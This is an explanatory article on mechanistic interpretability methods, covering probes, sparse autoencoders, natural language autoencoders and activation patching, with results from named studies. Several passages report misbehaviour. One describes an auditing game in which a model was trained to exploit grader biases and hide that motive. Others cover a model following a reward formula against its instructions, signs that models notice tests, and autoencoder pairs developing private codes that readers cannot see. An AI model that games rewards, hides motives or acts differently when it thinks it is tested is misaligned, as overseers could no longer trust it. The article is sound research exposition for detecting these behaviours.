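The team used a process of elimination to find out what a particular network had learned without trying every edit. The process starts with all the candidate descriptions that fit a log of 3,000 ordinary images. At each step, it finds the smallest edit for which two remaining candidates' predictions clearly differ, runs that edit on the network, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong output. It stops when no edit up to a chosen size would separate the survivors. It then issues a certificate that, if the true description was among the starting candidates, every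 survivor predicts the network's output to within 0.05 for all edits up to that size, including those nobody ran.

For this test the team built networks with a single unit for each digit. When the changes in colour could add up to at most half the distance from green to red, there were about 212 possible edits per image, and the process needed an average of 13.6 of them. The team also checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention. Across all settings, the true description was among the candidates in 1,728 runs, and every certificate from those runs was correct. Large language models rarely devote one unit to one concept, so using the method on them would first require working out which activations correspond to which variable.

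### A mistake that every candidate shares

The guarantee fails if the true description is not among the candidates. To test this, Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks with a bypass. In each network, one unit encoded the pointer's colour, and every candidate described the network as using this unit to choose between the left and right digits. But the part that made the choice did not use the unit and received the pointer information through separate layers. On ordinary images the unit and the separate layers always agreed. All the candidates were therefore wrong in the same way, as they would be if someone considered many versions of the equality circuit but none in which C does not depend on B1.

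The certificates remained correct as long as the team only edited images, because the candidates could still describe the networks' behaviour. When the permitted interventions included setting the unit directly, 97 per cent of runs at the higher of the two cost limits tested ended with a void certificate. The process only runs interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ. Every candidate predicted that setting the unit would redirect the choice of digit, so the process never ran the intervention that would have refuted them.

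The team then tried up to twenty interventions at random, regardless of what the candidates predicted. These checks refuted 69 per cent of the void certificates. Random checks can easily miss a mistake that affects few interventions. If a description is wrong for 5 per cent of interventions, twenty checks will all miss the error with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, while sixty checks would reduce this to about 5 per cent. Even so, a study that runs only the interventions its hypotheses suggest has no protection against an error those hypotheses share.

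### Two inputs that are always equal

A poor choice of inputs can hide a mistake too. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, another LessWrong post, gives a small example. A system has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output, X5, copies X3, so X1 alone determines the output. But suppose the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

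Someone now proposes a simpler description, in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. They correctly match Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but wrongly match Y1 with the input X2. To test the description, they intervene on the middle variable. With inputs (0, 0), setting X3 to 1 makes X5 equal 1 and leaves X2 at 0. The description predicts Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1, which matches the system. It passes for both pairs of inputs and both settings of X3, even though it makes X2 the source of the output. If the inputs could differ, testing (1, 0) would reveal the error, because the description predicts an output of 0 and the system gives 1.

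One commenter replied that every description has this problem, because for any limited set of inputs, one can construct another system that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. The post's author agreed, and added that researchers should think harder about which assumptions would exclude such systems. But the author's complaint was that the description gets the mechanism wrong even for the inputs tested. Another commenter would accept explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs if they specify the range, which here would mean adding the condition X1 = X2. The author answered that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

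In terms of Pearl's ladder, the description with the condition added is right about associations and about interventions on X3, but wrong about a counterfactual. On a run with inputs (0, 0), the output would have stayed at 0 if X2 alone had been 1, but the description implies that it would have changed. No ordinary input violates the condition, but an experimenter can violate it by setting X2 directly. So the author is right that stating the range of inputs doesn't repair the explanation.

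The post also suggests that the puzzle reveals a fundamental limitation of testing networks against simpler causal models. This is less convincing, because one intervention on X2 is enough to reject the description. Treating the two inputs as a single variable, an option mentioned in a footnote, would rule out that intervention, but then the claim that the output comes from X2 and not X1 would also have no meaning in the test.

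Trained networks can produce a similar illusion. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to work out whether "(p and q) or r" is true, where p, q and r are simple comparisons between items in the prompt. They found a state in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer. When they copied this state from one prompt into another, the output matched the hypothesis's prediction about 78 per cent of the time.

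They then looked for groups of prompts within which copying almost always worked as predicted. In one group, "p and q" was nearly always false. When it is false, the final answer is just r, so a state that tracks only r can be mistaken for one that holds the whole answer, much as X2 can be mistaken for X1 when the two are always equal. Copying between groups can distinguish these hypotheses. For example, a state can be copied from a prompt where "p and q" is true and r is false, so that the answer is true, into a prompt where "p and q" is false. The output should then be true if the state holds the answer, and false if it holds only r. In the experiment, copying between groups often failed to give the result the hypothesis predicted.

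The team trained a classifier to predict which group a new prompt belongs to, which gave them a condition, like X1 = X2, under which the original description works. They also treated the failures as a sign that the description lacked a variable. When they added "p and q" and searched again, they found a state at a later position in the same layer that matched the new variable almost perfectly.

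## What can be learned by reading activations

Copying states between prompts, as Li, Tan and colleagues did in GPT-2, takes an extra run for every change and a hypothesis about which state to copy. Researchers therefore often start by describing recorded activations without changing anything. They can train a probe to predict a chosen property, split the activations into parts and label each part, or have a language model describe them in English. Each method is scored on how well it does the task it was trained to do. A high score is evidence, but often for a weaker claim than the one in the description.

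### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher records the activations at one layer for many inputs and labels each input with the property of interest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations, like the refusal score s, and training adjusts the coefficients until the sums separate the labels as well as possible. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property is decodable, meaning that some formula of the permitted kind predicts it from the activations.

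Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, because whatever follows from the input also follows from the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that standard language models almost surely give different prompts different activations, and so preserve the whole input. In principle, then, someone could decode whether the number of words in a prompt is prime, even if nothing in the model depends on it. The theorem doesn't imply that such decoding would be easy.

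The meaning of a probe's success depends on how much the probe computes itself. In the equality circuit, a linear probe that reads only A1 and A2 can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly as matching or not. A probe with a hidden layer can get all four right because it can make the comparison itself, so its success wouldn't show whether the circuit compares A1 with A2. If a linear probe succeeds on some later state, the circuit has probably already made the comparison.

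Even then, the state may have no effect. Suppose the equality circuit has a spare unit, D, that is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches. D feeds into the output with a weight of zero, so C = same(B1, B2) + 0 × D. On all sixteen inputs, a probe that reads D correctly detects whether the first pair differs, but setting D to 0, 1 or 1,000 never changes C. B1 does affect C, but it carries the same information as D and is equally decodable, so no probe can show which of the two the circuit uses.

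### Random labels as a check on probes

Hewitt and Liang designed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a standard grammar task in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

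| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the large probe learns random labels nearly as well. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same size did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

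Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than from its second (96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). One explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

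Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a particular state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a random success above a random failure. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

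These controls limit how much a probe can gain from memorising or from a known shortcut, but they don't test whether the network uses the information. The spare unit D would score very well on Hewitt and Liang's measure, because a probe that reads a single 0 or 1 can memorise almost nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature labels

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start without a list of properties. An autoencoder is a small network that turns its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. If h is the list of activations, a common version computes:

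- f = the k largest entries of Wh + b, with every other entry set to 0
- ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize the squared distance between h and ĥ. The code f is much longer than h, but only a few of its entries are above zero for any one input. With the settings in one study discussed below, a list of 4,096 activations would get a code of 262,144 entries, with at most 32 above zero. Each entry, called a latent or feature, has its own direction in V, so the autoencoder approximates every list of activations as a mixture of a few directions.

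The training objective doesn't involve meaning, so latents are labeled after training. A language model reads passages in which a latent is most active and writes a label, such as "expressions of apology". In one method of scoring labels, called fuzzing, another language model gets the label and some passages with certain words marked, and identifies which marks correctly show where the latent was active.

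Reconstruction and labeling are scored separately. A good reconstruction score shows that a few directions at a time can approximate the activations. A good label score shows that the label predicts where the latent is active in text like the passages tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a label can pass this test by describing something that merely occurs alongside what the latent responds to, and then fail on different text.

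### The same scores from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a version of this with BERT, another early language model, using random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold, which unrelated patterns pass one time in twenty. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, but it doesn't explain why a simple probe also predicted sentiment from the random network better than chance. A random network still passes on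 information about which words are in the sentence, and words such as "awful" are good evidence of a bad review.

So researchers need to compare a probe's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on randomised copies, as well as with chance. The paper proposes running the same analysis on several copies. If there are 20 copies and the trained network outperforms them all, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to test whether it contributes to the result.

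Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text passed through Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and through copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

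In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random list of initial numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on a single-layer model also found that label scores separated trained from random weights, so the scores are sometimes informative.

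Random weights may do so well because they preserve sparse structure already present in the activations they multiply. Suppose a list of activations is x = Dz, where z has only a few non-zero entries (say, for the words and topics present) and D mixes them together. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z. The directions change, but the output still depends on the same few entries of z. A sparse autoencoder may therefore find them as easily after the random layer as before it. Real layers also include other operations, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can even make sparse structure more pronounced.

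A label such as "active on the word *the*" can accurately describe a latent in a random network, which has learned nothing, so a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as abstract features should. In the random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few.

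Another common test intervenes on the model instead of only reading its activations. It replaces the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The test makes sense only for a trained model, because a model with random weights predicts badly either way.

### Descriptions in plain English

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes a whole list of activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs a guess, ĥ, at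 the original activations. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average squared error:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

To report the result, the team divides this error by the error from always guessing the average activations, h̄, and subtracts the answer from 1:

Variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of the error from guessing the average.

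Unmodified copies wrote nonsense, so the team first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and described what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor could turn back into the right activations, and penalised it for moving too far from the original style. For three Claude models, the variance explained ended up between 0.6 and 0.8.

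Nothing in L requires z to be readable or true. In some early experiments without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the variance explained went up. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that training compares each reconstruction with one target and never with a set of alternatives, so a description does not have to rule out other accounts of the same activations.

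The descriptions contain useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The descriptions also contain many invented claims, which the team calls confabulations. A language model compared the claims in Opus 4.6's descriptions with the text Opus 4.6 had been reading. The text supported about 64 per cent of claims about its general theme, 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a famous source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.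 Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and the team recommends reading for themes instead of trusting single statements.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a description to change what a model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

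The team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. Then they added this direction to the model's real activations at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In one case, a starving rabbit's hunger became a ferocious mouse's. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or broken. Replacing the activations entirely with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. In an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, this replacement consistently produced "mouse" at a layer where previous research had located the planning.

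This is good evidence that something at the line break influences the rhyme and that the description helped to find it. The evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. But a direction built from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

A second experiment addresses that worry. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became more common, even though the edit mentioned no particular answer. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition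 towards a certain output, would respond to the steering in the same way. The original behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente's team reports that it did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld argue mainly that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what the state does. They imagine a description that says a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part would not make the reconstruction less accurate. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would matter only if the new words moved the reconstruction further from the target. Intervening on the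 state could test the explanation, because the two claims about what the model is doing imply different changes in the output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth does help reconstruction. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting one on an unrelated subject, and both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern is to be expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject, since true claims tend to be the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model was thinking.

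A replication in August 2026 tested how well false explanations can score. The team trained natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied what Claude wrote for the warm start. For one version, the team told Claude to write only false statements. After the warm start, this version explained 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. After reinforcement learning, it explained 0.68 and the normal one 0.70. But a language model that checked the claims against the text judged 99.3 per cent of those from the version started on false statements to be implausible.

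The normal version was not very truthful either. As training raised its reconstruction score, its share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower score, 0.61, but made far more true claims. The Qwen experiments show that an autoencoder can get a good reconstruction score even when almost all its claims are false, but they used a small model and little data, so they don't show how often larger systems make false claims.

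False descriptions can still carry information. If a verbaliser always swapped the words "dog" and "cat", a reconstructor could learn the swap and do just as well. The false warm-start texts also contained some true information, because Claude almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, which describes the end of the passage, reached 0.67.

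Reinforcement learning did remove material that carried no information. In another version, every warm-start summary ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. This statement disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12 per cent of training. Because it was the same for every input, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the input can still be useful to the reconstructor.

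Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims matter in descriptions from a released autoencoder for another version of Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound because the test often misses real dependence. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, while hiding their content words ruined the score. The reconstruction depended mostly on the general subject of the descriptions rather than their specific facts.

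Dingeto then built artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the two copies developed private codes, meaning false wording on which the reconstruction depended. With a separately trained reconstructor, dependence on the coded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while dependence on true claims survived. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own systems, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely changed the reconstruction. Their result is some evidence against codes hidden in the choice of words, but the test would not detect a code like the dog and cat swap, because a French translation of a false claim makes the same false claim.

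Dingeto's remedy is to train the model being read with extra linear probes, which reward it for keeping chosen facts easy to decode. In Pythia-160M, new probes then recovered the chosen content with scores of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training (chance is 0.5). A newly trained verbaliser still stated that content correctly less than half the time. The probes can be used to check the verbaliser's output, but they show only what the activations contain, not how the rest of the model uses it.

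### Whose knowledge a description contains

A verbaliser is a language model with knowledge of its own, so it may say true things that it didn't learn from the activations. It might also reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then comment on it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two older methods have these problems. Patchscopes inserts activations into a new prompt without further training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

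The first test used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, the team gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64 per cent correctly on average, Patchscopes 38 per cent, and the model without activations 64 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61, 27 and 68 per cent. Good results on these questions are therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the original text.

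The team then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a made-up favourite food. The target learned these facts, but the verbalisers had never seen them, and both methods got every question wrong. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned about the invented people. A verbaliser that relied only on the target's activations should have found none of these facts, but accuracy ranged from 12 to 50 per cent. There were few possible answers, so some correct ones may have been lucky guesses, but even those would have drawn on the verbaliser's knowledge of the invented attributes.

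These results concern models with about 8 billion weights and methods older than natural language autoencoders. A fairer test of newer methods would keep the text the same while changing what the model has learned. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which several copies of a model each learn to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All the copies receive the same user message, and a verbaliser trained on the original model reads their activations. On that message, a verbaliser that only reconstructs the text could not distinguish the copies.

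Anthropic's best evidence of practical value comes from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of the systems that grade AI models, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, and auditors with other tools less than 3 per cent. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. Given Li and colleagues' results, it may have drawn on those weights as well as the activations it was reading. That possibility hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what is wrong with the model, but it makes the result much weaker evidence about what a particular state encodes.

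### Finding something to test

In the most convincing use of natural language autoencoders so far, they helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model replied, and in one conversation before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model was treating some users as though English wasn't their first language. The team guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which only the prompts had been translated into English, and then found such data. The training data provided a separate check, so the descriptions didn't have to be accurate in detail.

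Some hypotheses are much harder to check, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations often suggest that it does. Anthropic reports such signs on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding test and in under 1 per cent of the real conversations it examined. The signs became less common, or stayed level, when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would show the same pattern. Artificial-looking prompts from real users would help to distinguish the two explanations, although nobody can observe the model's belief directly.

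Reading can also count against a hypothesis. If a state carries no information about whether the first pair matches, nothing later in the network can get that information from it. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a more complicated form. The evidence is stronger if a range of flexible probes fail with plenty of data. Reading can also narrow the search, because it takes much less computation than intervening at every layer and token. In the equality circuit with its spare unit, it would leave two candidates for the answer about the first pair, B1 and D, and overwriting each once would show which one the output depends on.

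## What can be learned by changing activations

Overwriting B1 and D is a simple test because the equality circuit is tiny and each state is either 0 or 1. In a language model, a researcher has to choose which value to write in, which prompts to use, and whether to change one component or several together. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

### Ablation, steering and patching

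A common test case is GPT-2 small's completion of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The model computes a score, or logit, for every candidate next word. Researchers subtract the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" to get a margin, and measure how it changes when they alter the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

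Ablation takes a component out of the computation by replacing its output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. If the margin falls, the result supports a statement such as "with this head's output at zero, the model favours Mary by less on these prompts".

The choice of replacement matters. Suppose a neuron's value is 12 on true statements and 10 on false ones. Setting it to 11 removes the difference between the two cases, but setting it to 0 puts it far below either value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale:

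λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value written in, m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on two matched prompts, and Δ is its value on the opposite prompt minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between the prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite prompt. In the example, zeroing the neuron reverses the signal on a true statement (a dose of −11) and exaggerates it on a false one (+11).

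Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them. Usually, a researcher records activations for many questions, each paired once with an answer that shows some behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. The steering vector s is the average difference between the two sets of activations, and the intervention is a → a + αs, where α sets the strength. The researcher then measures how far the model's scores shift towards answers that show the behaviour. A shift supports the claim that adding this vector at this strength makes the behaviour more likely on average, but it doesn't show that the model uses the vector when nobody adds it.

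A positive average effect doesn't support the claim that steering would have helped with a particular question. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour. The average shift was in the intended direction, but steering moved the scores the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3 to 50 per cent across the sets.

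Activation patching takes the new value from a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes saving some activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and writing them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". A large move supports the claim that, on these prompts, the difference between the landmarks reaches the answer through this state. The test can't detect states that handle features the prompts share, such as their language. To find those, the researcher could take the activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

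### Necessary and sufficient states

Patching can copy activations in either direction between a clean prompt, where the model shows some behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't. Noising writes a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the original value was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising writes a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple gates to show why these tests can disagree. In the table, components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

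| Rule for the output | Noising: set A to 0 in the clean run | Denoising: set A to 1 in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| A or B | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

A matters in both gates, but each test misses it in one of them. Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole mechanism. Restoring the last step before the output brings the behaviour back because the restored state already reflects the earlier steps needed to produce it.

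Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact relation between the two tests:

loss from noising = gain from denoising + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For one head in GPT-2 small that helps to write the correct name, denoising raised the margin by 2.575 on average, but noising lowered it by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. Someone who ran only the noising test would conclude that the head has little effect.

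The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. When the prompt swapped the names, the two tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. When it used three different names, so that none was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. But only the prompt with three names exposed heads involved in detecting the repeated name. One of them ranked second in the noising test with that prompt, but outside the top 26 with swapped names. Researchers therefore need several kinds of corrupted prompt as well as both directions of patching.

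### When either of two causes is enough

Even a correct result about one component may not reveal the mechanism. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a case of what philosophers call overdetermination. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would not identify either throw as a cause.

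The same thing can happen with numbers. For example, a component might add two inputs but cap the sum at 10, so that B = min(10, A₁ + A₂). If both inputs are 10, removing either one leaves B at 10, but removing both brings it down to 0. A weaker version is harder to notice. If both inputs are 8, removing each one separately lowers B by 2, for a total of 4, but removing both together lowers it by 10.

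The remedy is to remove both inputs together, and also to inject them one at a time into a run where both are absent. The second test detects each input because either one alone raises B from 0. Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes.

Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, which makes each one detectable. More recent work shows how much single ablations can miss, though it doesn't establish strict overdetermination. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of heads whose joint removal pushed a target probability above one half. The search found 50 sets with at least two heads, and removing any one of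 these heads alone never reached the target. Nearly every head was necessary to its set, but this was almost inevitable because the search had already discarded unnecessary heads.

### Chains of causes that do not connect

Researchers often find that A affects B and that B affects C, and conclude that A affects C. Mueller gives a well-known counterexample. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

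In a network, this can happen when one component reaches another by two routes that cancel out. Suppose B = 3A and C = 10 + B − 3A, and A is 1:

- Changing A from 1 to 0 changes B from 3 to 0.
- Setting B to 0 while A stays at 1 changes C from 10 to 7.
- Changing A from 1 to 0 and letting B follow leaves C at 10.

Both links are real, but the chain has no overall effect. Language models have many such second routes because the residual stream carries earlier results around every component.

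A chain from A through B to C is guaranteed to be connected if A can bring about every value of B and every route from A to C passes through B. The equality circuit meets both conditions. With A2 fixed, changing A1 switches B1 between 0 and 1, and A1 affects the output only through B1. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads in real networks will rarely meet these conditions.

If a diagram of a mechanism includes only components that affect the output, it may leave out the steps that explain how an important state arises. In Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a state in layer 3 that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their diagram showed nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that state instead of on the next word, and found a chain from states that respond to particular numbers, through states that respond to sequences of numbers, to states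 that respond to increasing sequences.

Researchers can treat each arrow as a claim about two neighbouring components and test longer chains separately. They can test a single arrow by path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other routes unchanged.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also be hard to interpret because other components may compensate for the ones removed, which researchers call self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three heads in GPT-2 small that normally help to write "Mary". The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads, which earlier research had identified, roughly tripled their direct contribution to it, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The 0.28 drop from removing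 the three main heads can therefore be a badly wrong estimate of how much they contribute to the margin.

In the same model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task with values from corrupted prompts, and the margin fell by 4.75 on average. When they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing just the 26 reduced the margin more on 860 of 1,000 prompts, so a few outliers don't explain the difference. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit isn't, so no single number describes their contribution.

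Gong and colleagues account for self-repair by ablating each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed. They then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are gone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that measured only the intact model. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. To use the method, researchers must already know which main heads to remove.

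The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many such components are active all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the dose λ to these neurons and measured the contribution E of components further along, which closely followed a straight line:

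E = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the normal model, where λ is 1, the component contributes −1.5, so it opposes the correct verdict. It contributes 0.5 when λ is 0 and 2.5 when λ is −1. γ stays the same throughout. The contribution rises because the main neurons had been lowering it and the ablation removed that effect, although it may look as if the component has started compensating for the ablation.

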